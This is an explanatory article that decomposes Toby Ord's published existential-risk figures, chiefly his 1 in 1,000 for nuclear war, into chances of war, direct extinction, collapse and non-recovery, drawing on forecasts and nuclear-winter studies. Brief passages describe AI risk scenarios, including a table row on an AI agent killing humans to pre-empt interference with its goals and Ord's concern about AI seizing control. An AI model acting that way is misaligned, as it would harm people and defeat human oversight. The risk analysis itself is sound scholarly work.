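# Implied non-recovery probabilities in published rankings of AI, nuclear and pandemic risk

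## What the rankings claim, and the probabilities inside them

An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors in a state they can never escape. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have estimated the probabilities of such risks since at least the 1990s. Some have used their estimates to rank several hazards, for example placing artificial intelligence (AI) above pandemics and pandemics above nuclear war. Readers can use these rankings to help decide which problem deserves their money or their working life.

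Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known ranking in *The Precipice* (2020). Each of his numbers combines the probability that a catastrophe happens with the probability that humanity never recovers from it. A reader who sees his estimate of "1 in 1,000" that nuclear war will destroy humanity's potential cannot tell whether he thinks a nuclear war is unlikely, or thinks one is fairly likely but expects humanity to recover.

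### Ord's estimates

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | As a percentage | Compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 100 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 3.3% | about 33 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | one tenth |

These four rows come from a longer table, which also lists climate change at 1 in 1,000 and a total of 1 in 6 across all hazards. Michael Aird reproduced the table in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* and knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive.

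Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could mean extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, or a dystopia that nobody can undo. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, not to the moment when people die. So if a war in 2110 left survivors with no way to recover, the catastrophe would fall inside his hundred years even if they took until 2300 to die out.

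Ord presents the numbers as his own subjective best guesses, accurate to about an order of magnitude. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep them separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book, and he used asteroids to illustrate the difference. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth this century. The aftermath is much less certain, including whether people would have stockpiled food and whether anyone would survive. Even for the best-understood hazard, then, estimates of what would follow the event rest mostly on judgement.

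### Splitting one number into several

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. If a commuter's first train runs late one day in five, and she misses her connection on half of those days, the chance of a missed connection given a late train is 1/2. This is written P(missed | late), where the bar means "given". The chance that her train is late and she misses her connection on any one morning is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10. Her neighbour's train, on another line, runs late every other day, but he has longer to change and misses his connection on only one late day in five, so his chance is 1/2 × 1/5, also 1/10.

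Readers who know only the two results will think the commuters have the same problem. If readers also know how often her train runs late, they can recover the conditional probability by division: 1/10 ÷ 1/5 = 1/2. The same division works on a risk ranking. It gives an implied probability, which is a factor that the author did not state but that follows from two published figures.

For existential risk the split needs more parts, because a disaster can end humanity's potential by more than one route:

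risk = P(event) × [P(direct extinction | event) + P(collapse | event) × P(non-recovery | collapse)]

The event is the initiating disaster, such as a full-scale nuclear war or a global pandemic, and P(event) is the chance of at least one within the period. Direct extinction means that the disaster and its immediate consequences, including famine, kill everyone. Collapse means the worldwide loss of civilisation, with survivors. Non-recovery means those survivors and their descendants never regain humanity's potential. A collapse by definition leaves somebody alive, so the two routes inside the bracket are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add. Strictly, the last factor should also be conditional on the event, since the odds of recovery may be different after a pandemic, which leaves buildings standing, than after a nuclear war, which does not.

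The bracket as a whole is the conditional existential probability, the chance that the event, once it has happened, ends in existential catastrophe by any route. It has no term for Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. That omission probably matters little for wars and pandemics, though an author who feared a permanent tyranny after a nuclear war would have to add one. It matters more for AI, because people might survive without a collapse but live under systems they could not remove. For AI, the relevant factor is the permanence probability, the chance that a loss of human control to AI is never reversed.

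As an invented example, suppose an author believes that a certain disaster has a 20% chance of happening this century. If it happens, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of causing a collapse, and a collapse has a 30% chance of being permanent. The chance of non-recovery if the disaster happens is therefore 1% + (10% × 30%) = 4%, and the overall risk is 20% × 4% = 0.8%, or 1 in 125. If the author publishes only the 1 in 125, a reader who finds the 20% elsewhere can divide to get the 4%, but can't recover the 1%, 10% and 30% used to calculate it.

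That 4% is the bracket. It is tempting to call it the chance that humanity fails to recover, but the author put that chance at 30%. All the following beliefs produce the same 4%, and so the same place in a ranking:

| P(direct extinction given event) | P(collapse given event) | P(non-recovery given collapse) | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| 0% | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 4% |
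| 4% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

In the bottom row every collapse ends in recovery and the whole risk comes from extinction. To isolate the non-recovery probability a reader needs two more figures, and has to subtract before dividing:

P(non-recovery | collapse) = [risk ÷ P(event) − P(direct extinction | event)] ÷ P(collapse | event)

With the author's figures, the probability of non-recovery after a collapse is (4% − 1%) ÷ 10% = 30%. Forgetting to subtract the 1% chance of direct extinction would give 40%, and also treating collapse as certain would give 4%. So a claim that a ranking "assumes a 4% chance of non-recovery" usually combines separate beliefs about direct extinction, collapse and recovery.

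Ord's AI figure is a hundred times his nuclear one. That difference could come entirely from the chance of the event or entirely from the chance of not recovering from it, and the table alone does not show which. Ord gave rough factors for both hazards in the interview, but few other people have done anything similar. Aird's database of published estimates, last updated in May 2020, has a separate sheet for conditional ones. The main sheet has dozens of entries. The conditional sheet has six, with four on AI, two on nuclear war and none under the heading for biological risk.

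### Origin, scaling and endgame

A different split comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 article about how to divide a budget between ways of preventing extinction. They ask of any risk how it starts, how it grows to global scale and how it reaches everybody, and they call these phases origin, scaling and endgame. A layer of defence stands in the way at each phase: prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction is then a plain product, p = c × g × e, where

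- c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- g is the probability that the catastrophe gets past the response and becomes global, given that it has happened;
- e is the probability that a global catastrophe gets past humanity's resilience and causes extinction.

How these letters correspond to the formula depends on which stage counts as the event. If c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 4%, the product is again 0.8%. If the event is a global pandemic, P(event) is c × g = 20% and the conditional probability in the bracket is e = 4%. If the event is the first outbreak, P(event) is c = 40% and the bracket is g × e = 2%. The conditional probability is half as large in the second case, although the estimates of c, g and e are the same.

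The endgame factor e contains both routes of the bracket. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide endgames into direct ones, which kill everyone, and indirect ones, which take away the species' ability to last. Four of their worked examples show where each path belongs:

| Path to extinction | Origin | Scaling | Endgame | Term in the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector: people carry it everywhere | Direct extinction |
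| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage: a few people trigger vast damage | Habitat: the environment no longer supports people | Direct extinction |
| A proxy war escalates to nuclear war and irreversible collapse | Conflict | Leverage | Capability: society loses something it needs to last | Collapse × non-recovery |
| An AI agent kills humans to pre-empt interference with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency: something sets out to reach everyone | Direct extinction |

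Nuclear war appears under both terms, which is a good reason not to read a nuclear figure as a statement about recovery alone. The two schemes also define "direct" differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a nuclear winter that starves everyone an indirect risk because it works by ruining the habitat, but the formula counts it as direct extinction because nobody is left to rebuild. They also discuss a borderline case, a disaster that kills 99.9999% of people. About 8,000 of eight billion people would survive, so the disaster is technically a collapse, though the probability of non-recovery might be very high. An analyst can classify such a case under either term and get the same total, provided the probabilities in both terms use the same classification.

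The two schemes differ more seriously in which outcomes they count. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out to cover only extinction and explicitly exclude other existential risks. They include an unrecovered collapse in e because a later disaster might kill the weakened survivors, perhaps after hundreds or thousands of years. This fits poorly with their definition of p as the chance that a risk causes extinction within a set timeframe, "say by 2100". Ord avoids this problem by dating the catastrophe to the point of no return.

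In a pure product, halving any factor halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative reductions, not absolute ones. That conclusion carries over to P(event) and to the bracket as a whole, but not to the non-recovery probability, which affects only one of the terms added inside the bracket. In the invented example, halving the chance of the event cuts the risk from 0.8% to 0.4%, but halving non-recovery from 30% to 15% cuts it only to 0.5%, because the 1% chance of direct extinction is unchanged.

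### Checks before dividing

Dividing one person's risk estimate by another person's event probability makes sense only if both figures cover the same event, outcome and period, and rest on the same assumption about what people will do in the meantime. Published figures often differ in at least one of these ways.

Differences in time period are the easiest to correct. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, which sounds worse than Ord's 1 in 6 over one century. If the risk is spread evenly, a 70% chance of surviving five centuries means a 93.1% chance of surviving each one (the fifth root of 0.7), so Aird records a risk of 6.9% per century. A survey at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risk Conference had a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, a span of 92 years, and the same conversion raises it only to 20.5% per century. The conversion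 assumes a constant yearly risk, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for technologies that do not exist yet. The worst mistake is dividing a hundred-year risk by a one-year event probability, which can inflate the implied non-recovery probability almost a hundredfold. The starting date also matters. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given almost four years after the book came out, Ord estimated that about five years of changes had accumulated, because he had to finish the text well before publication.

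Outcomes cause more trouble, because people say "extinction" when they mean something wider. In the interview, Robert Wiblin introduced Ord's table as the chances of human extinction, but Ord described the total as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also describes the book as an analysis of "risks to human extinction". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers equating existential catastrophe with extinction and rejects the idea. In the invented example above, a risk figure that covered only direct extinction would give a bracket of 1% instead of 4%.

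A difference in the outcomes being estimated can explain a disagreement or make it worse. The 2008 survey's medians for extinction by 2100 were 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for the single biggest engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars and 0.05% for the single biggest natural pandemic. Ord ranks these risks in the same order. His 10% for AI might be higher than the survey's 5% only because he counts all existential catastrophes, of which extinction is one kind. For the same reason, the survey's figure for nuclear war should be lower than his, but it is ten times higher. The respondents must have thought nuclear war more dangerous than Ord does, either in its likelihood or its consequences.

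The event needs a threshold, as the example of the outbreak and the global pandemic showed. "Nuclear war" may mean one detonation or thousands. With AI it is hard even to say what kind of event the figure covers. Aird's post lists five candidates for what "unaligned AI" might include:

- systems that do not try to follow their operators' instructions or values;
- systems that try to, and make catastrophic mistakes;
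- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that pursue what humanity believes it values and not what it really values;
- systems that do harm as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategies.

Ord writes mostly about the first of these, an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions others, and Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. Anyone who divides that figure by the probability of one kind of AI disaster may therefore be dividing a total by the probability of only one part. The last item could also belong in the nuclear row. Ord's own split for AI starts from the creation of something more intelligent than humanity, not from a loss of control, so another author's probability for "the event" may not be a substitute for his.

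Finally, estimates differ in what they assume people will do about the danger. Many assume business as usual, with today's level of effort carried forward, while Ord's allow for the efforts he expects people to make. He told Wiblin and colleagues that without those efforts he would put the risk at about 1 in 3 rather than 1 in 6. He prefers the lower figure because a probability ordinarily means a best guess at what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define.

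Dividing a risk estimate that allows for new safeguards by a business-as-usual chance of disaster makes the bracket too low. Suppose the 20% chance of disaster in the invented example already allows for new safeguards, and would be 40% without them. A reader who divides the published 0.8% risk by somebody else's business-as-usual 40% gets a bracket of 2% instead of 4%, and concludes that the author is more hopeful about survival than he is. Doubling Ord's figures first would not fix this, because he gave a business-as-usual number only for the total. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, asked Ord where he expected the extra effort to come. He pointed to AI and engineered pandemics, where he thinks near misses will alarm people into acting, so the mismatch is probably largest in the top two rows of the table.

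## Recovering the factors behind Ord's nuclear war figure

Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war is the easiest in his table to factor, because he has said roughly how he would do it. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Their product is 0.1%, the figure in the book. He had expected a higher figure but lowered his estimate while doing the research.

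The factors come from the same conversation, so both refer to a full-scale war, not just any use of a nuclear weapon.

The meaning of the 2% is less clear. Koehler restated it as the chance that humanity goes extinct if there is a war, and Ord agreed, although his own phrase, "the end of human potential", covers more than extinction. If the 2% were all extinction, the nuclear figure wouldn't depend on the chance of recovery. If part of it comes from collapses that leave survivors, that part depends on whether they rebuild. Ord clarified this four years later in a forum comment.

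### Ord's reasons for 2%

Nuclear winter is the main known way a nuclear war could threaten people everywhere. *The Precipice* describes how burning cities would send smoke high above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. The smoke would stay for years, darkening the sky and chilling the Earth, and crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Millions might die in the explosions and billions from hunger.

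Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he found nuclear winter plausible and very severe, but thought it would have difficulty killing everyone. Researchers' opinions were among the things that persuaded him most. He said that the people now working on nuclear winter do not suggest it could cause extinction, and when asked they say they can't really see how it would. The astronomer Carl Sagan did think it could. Ord gives weight to the current researchers' doubts because he would expect people who study a catastrophe for a living to hold the most extreme views of it. That is a reasonable inference about extinction, but it is less informative about collapse, because a climate scientist can be confident that somebody would survive a nuclear winter without having any view on whether the survivors would keep their hospitals and power stations running.

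Ord's argument about collapse relies mostly on geography. New Zealand and the south-east of Australia are unlikely targets, the sea would moderate their climate, and people there could fish. They might be unable to buy microprocessors from China, but he saw no clear reason for their industrial society to stop. He makes the same argument in the book, saying it is hard to see why they would not survive with most of their technology and institutions intact.

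Several people have disputed this. In *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a set of quick thoughts from May 2020, Michael Aird accepted that New Zealand would probably escape both bombing and extreme crop losses, but he could easily imagine it collapsing for other reasons. Perhaps over a billion people might try to get in, panicking governments might attack it, trade would stop suddenly, and nobody knows how a population would react to the death of most of the world. Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, started from the hypothesis that southern islands might keep a complex technological society going, but warned that a war could cut supply chains with disastrous knock-on effects. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) does not regard radiation as a major danger to the country after a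 war in the Northern Hemisphere, but it also questions Ord's assumption. The last thorough national study, which drew on 300 experts and officials, was by then about 35 years old.

These objections apply much more to the chance of collapse than to the chance of extinction, because New Zealand would still have people in it even if it lost its industry and government.

One reason Ord gave in the interview for not going well below 2% was that arsenals could grow. Radioactive fallout from all the weapons at the height of the Cold War would not have threatened extinction, but a future arms race could produce ten or a hundred times as many. He gave the example of a country that expects a first strike to destroy 99% of its weapons, and so has a reason to build a hundred times the number it wants to have left.

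His other reason was that scientists may have missed something. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so there may be further effects that nobody has thought of. Filling the upper atmosphere with soot would also be unprecedented in human history. He said he worried mainly about the risk from such unknown effects. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord wrote that there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, "nor a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation".

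So the 2% is mostly an allowance for ignorance, which makes it difficult to check. Even if better climate models showed that nuclear winter would be milder than people fear, Ord could still keep much of his 2%, because he never derived it from a particular model of nuclear winter.

In that talk he also concluded that "Nuclear risk is up", but did not say by how much. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, which affects the 5%, and he expected stockpiles to rise after decades of decline, which affects the 2%. The 0.1% is therefore his estimate from when he wrote the book, and he would probably give a higher number now.

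### Splitting the 2% into extinction and collapse

Ord's forum comment appeared in May 2024 under Benjamin Todd's post *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). He was replying to a commenter called Arepo, who had complained that the book defines existential risk broadly but discusses disasters such as nuclear war almost entirely in terms of immediate extinction, which Arepo suspected was a tiny part of the harm. Ord said that his working assumption for many risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions, was that civilisational collapse was something like ten times as likely as direct extinction and had a 90% chance of recovery. Collapse without recovery therefore contributed about as much risk as direct extinction, and including it roughly doubled his estimates.

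This supplies what the interview left out. Call the chance of direct extinction, given a war, x. The steps are then:

1. Collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction, so its chance is 10x.
2. One collapse in ten is permanent, so the chance of a permanent collapse is 10x × 10% = x.
3. The two routes together come to x + x = 2x.
4. Ord put that total at 2%, so x = 1%.

A full-scale nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction directly and a 10% chance of causing a collapse, which in turn has a 10% chance of being permanent. The total chance of direct extinction or permanent collapse, given such a war, is therefore 1% + (10% × 10%) = 2%. Out of 100,000 centuries that start out like this one, 5% would contain a full-scale nuclear war, for a total of 5,000 wars.

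| What follows the war | Chance, given a war | Out of 5,000 wars |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extinction | 1% | 50 |
| Collapse without recovery | 1% | 50 |
| Collapse, then recovery | 9% | 450 |
| Neither extinction nor collapse | 89% | 4,450 |

Ord's figure includes only the first two rows, which total 100 existential catastrophes in 100,000 centuries, or 1 in 1,000. It excludes the third row, however many people die, because humanity recovers.

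Ord did not publish this breakdown, which combines two remarks he made four years apart. He hedged both with "something like", and the second was about a whole group of risks. Still, the remarks fit together fairly well. He wrote the comment in the past tense, to explain how he had reached the book's estimates. Vasco Grilo, who replied the same day, also took it to mean that half of the 0.1% was direct extinction. Grilo then asked Ord to explain how he had arrived at all the book's estimates, splitting them into factors if he had done it that way.

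The book supports the general structure. Its first chapter says people came to fear that nuclear war could end humanity through extinction or permanent collapse, and the passage on New Zealand calls an unrecoverable collapse unlikely. Neither passage gives a probability for either route. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the book makes no real claim about the likelihood of an unrecoverable collapse, and that whether it contributes more risk than direct extinction depends on the hazard. In a second comment under Todd's post, he pointed to a page of the book about whether depleted resources would make it harder for civilisation to re-emerge. He still thought rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time, which is consistent with a 90% chance of recovery.

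In the interview, Ord said that by collapse he meant the end of civilisation altogether, a return to how people lived 15,000 years ago, and that it was very hard to see how a nuclear war could cause that. A 10% chance sounds high for something so hard to imagine. Perhaps he had a milder collapse in mind in 2024, such as the loss of industry, or perhaps most of the 10% is again an allowance for unforeseen effects. His remarks are too brief to tell which.

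### How the figure changes with the chance of recovery

With the 2% split up, a reader who disagrees with Ord about recovery can put in another number and leave the rest alone. Writing r for the non-recovery probability:

risk = 5% × (1% + 10% × r) = 0.05% + 0.5% × r

The 0.05% is the risk of direct extinction, and the 0.5% is the chance of both a nuclear war and a collapse during the century. The table uses Ord's own r of 10%, the most hopeful and most pessimistic views he had come across (0.1% and 90%), and the limiting case in which civilization never recovers from a collapse.

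| Non-recovery probability r | 0.5% × r | Total risk | As odds | Share from direct extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005% | about 0.05% | 1 in 1,980 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.55% | 1 in 182 | 9% |

Lowering r from 10% to 0.1% makes permanent collapse a hundred times less likely but only halves the total risk. At r = 10%, the collapse route contributes 0.05%, which is the most that greater optimism about recovery can remove. The other 0.05% comes from wars that leave no survivors. Pessimism can change the total more, since r can rise by 90 percentage points but fall by only 10, and each point changes the risk by 0.005 percentage points. Even at r = 100%, the total is five and a half times Ord's figure and about 18 times smaller than his 10% for AI. Ord claimed only to have the right order of magnitude,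 so if his other factors are sound, every value of r gives a total within his stated margin of error.

A reader who knows only the 5% × 2% split could mistake the 2% for Ord's chance of non-recovery. If they believe the true chance is 90%, they would then calculate 5% × 90% = 4.5%, which would make nuclear war a bigger risk than engineered pandemics. But this calculation assumes that every full-scale nuclear war causes civilisation to collapse. Including Ord's 10% chance of collapse lowers the result to 5% × 10% × 90%, or about 0.5%.

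The stability at the low end depends on the 1% chance of direct extinction, which is the factor with the least evidence behind it. Ord knows of no mechanism that would produce it, and Grilo objected that it implied a yearly extinction risk some 843,000 times his own estimate. If that 1% were effectively zero, the formula would shrink to 0.5% × r, making the risk proportional to r. Ord's r of 10% would then give a risk of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and an r of 0.1% would give 1 in 200,000. Optimism about recovery therefore makes the risk tiny only if one also doubts that a war could kill everyone.

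The "ten times as likely" in Ord's comment matters less. If collapse were only five times as likely as direct extinction, with the bracket still at 2% and Ord's r still at 10%, x would be 1.33% and the chance of collapse 6.7%. Raising r to 90% would then give a total risk of 0.37%, compared with 0.5% when collapse is ten times as likely. At twenty times as likely, the total would be 0.63%.

The threshold for collapse could make a larger difference. As an illustration using Ord's strict definition, if 2% of full-scale nuclear wars would end civilisation altogether and half of those collapses would be permanent, the bracket is still 1% + (2% × 50%) = 2%, and the published figure is still 0.1%. But the formula becomes 0.05% + 0.1% × r, so the total can't exceed 0.15% even if recovery is impossible. An r from another author therefore belongs in Ord's formula only if that author means the same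 kind of collapse. For example, a 50% chance of non-recovery from a return to the Stone Age doesn't apply to the loss of industry, which might be both more likely and easier to reverse.

### Nuclear war as a risk factor

Ord added in his comment under Todd's post that he had not counted nuclear war's role as a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes. His example was that being on the brink of nuclear war could make the world more dangerous even if the war never came. The split omits this because it starts with a war and counts only extinction and permanent collapse. It also assigns no risk to the 89% of wars that cause neither, though a world that had just fought one might be less able to cope with the next disaster.

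The indirect risk missing from Ord's figure for nuclear war could be larger than the figure itself. Wiblin and colleagues quote Ord's estimate that wars between great powers effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, over ten times his 0.1% for nuclear war. Subtracting one from the other would not isolate the indirect effect of nuclear weapons, because a great-power war need not be nuclear and the larger estimate includes indirect effects. But the gap suggests that 0.1% is a poor guide to how much good removing the threat of nuclear war would do.

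However, adding a risk factor's contribution to the nuclear row would count the same risk twice. Suppose the threat of nuclear war leads rival governments to rush their AI projects, which raises AI risk from 9.5% to 10%. Ending the threat would then reduce AI risk alone by half a percentage point, five times the figure in the nuclear row. The 10% for AI already includes that half point.

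## Choosing a probability of nuclear war and of the collapse it might cause

A reader who accepts how Ord's nuclear figure is split may still want to use different numbers. Ord gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years, while *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a 20–50% chance of a nuclear war over the same period. Much of that gap probably comes from definitions, because the guide's figure covers nuclear wars of any size.

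### Forecasts of nuclear war

80,000 Hours gathered every forecast since 2000 that it could find and converted each to a yearly rate. The last column below shows those rates extended to a century.

| What counts | Who made the forecast, and for when | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Lugar survey of experts, 2004–2014 | 2.21% | 89% |
| Nuclear war | Applied Physics Laboratory, for 2021 | 1.00% | 63% |
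| Detonation as an act of war | Metaculus (a forecasting website), 2024–2050 | 0.92% | 60% |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | Forecasting tournament, 2022–2030 | 0.54–0.61% | 42–46% |
| Detonation by a state kills at least one person | Good Judgment Inc, 2018–2021 | 0.40% | 33% |
| Nuclear war kills at least a million people | 2008 conference survey, to 2100 | 0.39% | 32% |
| Nuclear exchange | Metaculus, 2024–2070 | 0.28% | 24% |

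Adding up a yearly rate of 1% a hundred times would make war certain, which is wrong. The correct method goes through the chance of peace:

1. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is 99%.
2. The chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%.
3. The chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or 36.6%.
4. The chance of at least one war is therefore 100% − 36.6% = 63.4%.

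Ord's 5% per century is equivalent to about 0.051% per year, or 1 in 1,950. Even the lowest rate in the table is more than five times that.

80,000 Hours warns that assuming the same independent risk every year may inflate forecasts made for short periods. This problem is worst for the Lugar figure, whose yearly rate corresponds to a 20% chance of an attack in the ten years to 2014 and an 89% chance over a century. No attack happened in those ten years, and the experts may have thought only that the decade ahead was dangerous.

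The table is also a poor guide to how much the definition matters, because different people made the forecasts at different times. A weapon that kills over 1,000 people should be rarer than one that kills at least one, but it has the higher rate, perhaps partly because the definition with the lower threshold excludes terrorists. The two Metaculus rows are a fairer comparison because they come from the same website in the same year. Between them, the yearly rate falls by about two thirds, from 0.92% for any detonation in war to 0.28% for a nuclear exchange.

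History doesn't settle which rate to use. In a post on its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute says forecasters disagreed about what to count. Counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years gives 1.3% or 2.6% per year. Forecasters who excluded the Second World War as an exception, or who counted only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, found no events. Some of them then used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. Here the limit is 3/77, or 3.9%, so the record since 1945 is compatible with every rate in the table and with Ord's much lower one.

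None of these forecasts is about a full-scale war. The closest substitute is 80,000 Hours' own best guess of about 1 in 10 that a nuclear catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. That is twice Ord's 5% for a full-scale war, but it might also cover a regional war followed by a severe famine. Multiplying a 10% chance of full-scale war by Ord's 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential gives a total of 0.2%, instead of the 0.1% that Ord's 5% gives.

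It would be a mistake to use the 63% instead, which would give 1.3%, because most of the wars in a forecast of "any nuclear use" would not be full-scale. A figure for wars of any size must also be multiplied by the chance that a nuclear war becomes full-scale. 80,000 Hours' 20–50% and Ord's 5% are consistent if that chance is between a tenth and a quarter.

### From soot to famine

The chance of collapse depends heavily on nuclear winter, because the explosions alone could not reach enough people. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would take around 175,000 800-kiloton warheads to destroy every urban area on Earth, and the nuclear powers have about 12,000 warheads of all sizes. To predict the famine a war would cause, researchers have to estimate how much soot the burning cities would produce, how much of it would reach the stratosphere (the layer of air above the rain), how long it would stay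 there and how much sunlight it would block. They then have to estimate the effect on crops and how well people would adapt.

Two groups disagree about the first few steps. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon, with colleagues, have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 warheads of 15 kilotons. In their models, the world cools by about 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same war and found cooling of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Each group has criticised the other's model. 80,000 Hours finds both criticisms plausible and guesses that the cooling would be between 0 and 2°C.

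Counting papers does not help much. Christian Ruhl lists nine papers on cooling, and 80,000 Hours found none to add. Robock or Toon wrote or co-wrote six of the nine. A 2016 paper by Pausata and colleagues broadly agrees with those six, but Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons funded it. The US Departments of Energy and Defense paid for the Los Alamos work. These interests justify caution about both sides, but not dismissing either. As one team in the forecasting tournament noted, scientists may campaign for arms control because their models frighten them, not the other way round.

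All of this uncertainty carries over to the estimates of famine. Drawing on a summary by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, 80,000 Hours writes that cooling of more than 1°C could plausibly kill around a billion people, and cooling of about 4°C around eight billion. The second figure is better read as a sign that famine could be extremely severe than as a count of the dead. Eight billion is roughly everyone, but the same guide calls extinction from nuclear winter highly unlikely, partly because models suggest that people in much of the southern hemisphere would survive. For the war between India and Pakistan, 80,000 Hours guesses that famine might kill up to two billion people, with a much lower median.

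The largest case in the famine modelling by Xia and colleagues (2022) has 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Vasco Grilo, who had questioned Ord about his estimates, considers that amount pessimistic. He pointed out in a comment on the forum post *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review* that it is still 1% of one estimate of the soot from the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 paper that also included a case with 150 million tonnes, put the chance of such a war leaving no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

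Ord's remarks imply a 1% chance of direct extinction, at least a hundred times Oman's estimate. The two don't quite conflict, because Oman was judging one scenario with known effects, while Ord was mostly allowing for larger arsenals and undiscovered effects. A reader who trusts the climate scientists and sees little reason to fear unknown effects should use a figure much lower than 1%.

### From famine to collapse

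These studies estimate cooling, lost food and deaths, but not the chance that civilisation collapses or that survivors fail to rebuild it.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, defines collapse as a drastic fall in both population and political, economic and social complexity, worldwide and for a long time. A famine model can help estimate the fall in population, but it is almost no help in estimating the loss of complexity. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a study which found that New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for its people in a nuclear winter. But New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and a harvest model that assumes working tractors can't be used to predict whether the country would keep them running.

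Readers therefore have to use their own judgement to choose a chance of collapse. The table below shows how much that choice matters when the chance of direct extinction is held at the implied 1% and the chance of non-recovery at Ord's 10%.

| Chance of collapse, given war | Total risk if the chance of war is 5% | Total risk if the chance of war is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
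| 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Raising the chance of collapse from 2% to 50% makes the total only five times larger, because Ord expects humanity to recover from nine in ten collapses. The same increase would have a much larger effect if recovery were less likely.

The chance of war and the chance that it causes collapse are also connected. 80,000 Hours notes that international tension leads countries to build more warheads and also makes war more likely, so there is a decent chance that any nuclear war this century would follow an arms race. In that case, today's arsenals are the wrong basis for estimating the chance of collapse. Suppose there is an even chance of an arms race. With one, the chance of war is 8% and the chance that the war destroys humanity's potential is 3%. Without one, the chances are 2% and 0.5%. The risk is then half of 8% × 3% plus half of 2% × 0.5%, or 0.125%. Multiplying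 the two averages, 5% and 1.75%, gives 0.0875%, which is too low because the 1.75% weights both cases equally, although four out of five wars would follow an arms race.

### Direct and indirect risk

In his remarks, Ord divides his nuclear figure evenly between direct extinction and collapse without recovery. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours guide put the direct existential risk below 0.01% and the indirect risk around ten times higher. That would make the total about 0.1%, close to Ord's, but with roughly nine tenths of it indirect.

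The two splits use "ten times" for different comparisons. Ord assumed that collapse was ten times as likely as direct extinction *before* allowing for recovery, while 80,000 Hours compared direct and indirect existential risk *after* allowing for it. If collapse were ten times as likely as direct extinction and accounted for all the indirect risk, the earlier 80,000 Hours figures would require every collapse to be permanent.

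A more natural reading is that "indirect" covered other routes as well. The earlier guide defined direct risk as excluding secondary effects, and the current one gives nuclear winter as an example of a secondary effect. If the earlier guide also counted nuclear winter as a secondary effect, some of what Ord calls direct extinction would have counted as indirect. The current guide also discusses knock-on effects that Ord left out of his figure, such as a weakened society succumbing to a pandemic or warlords getting hold of powerful weapons.

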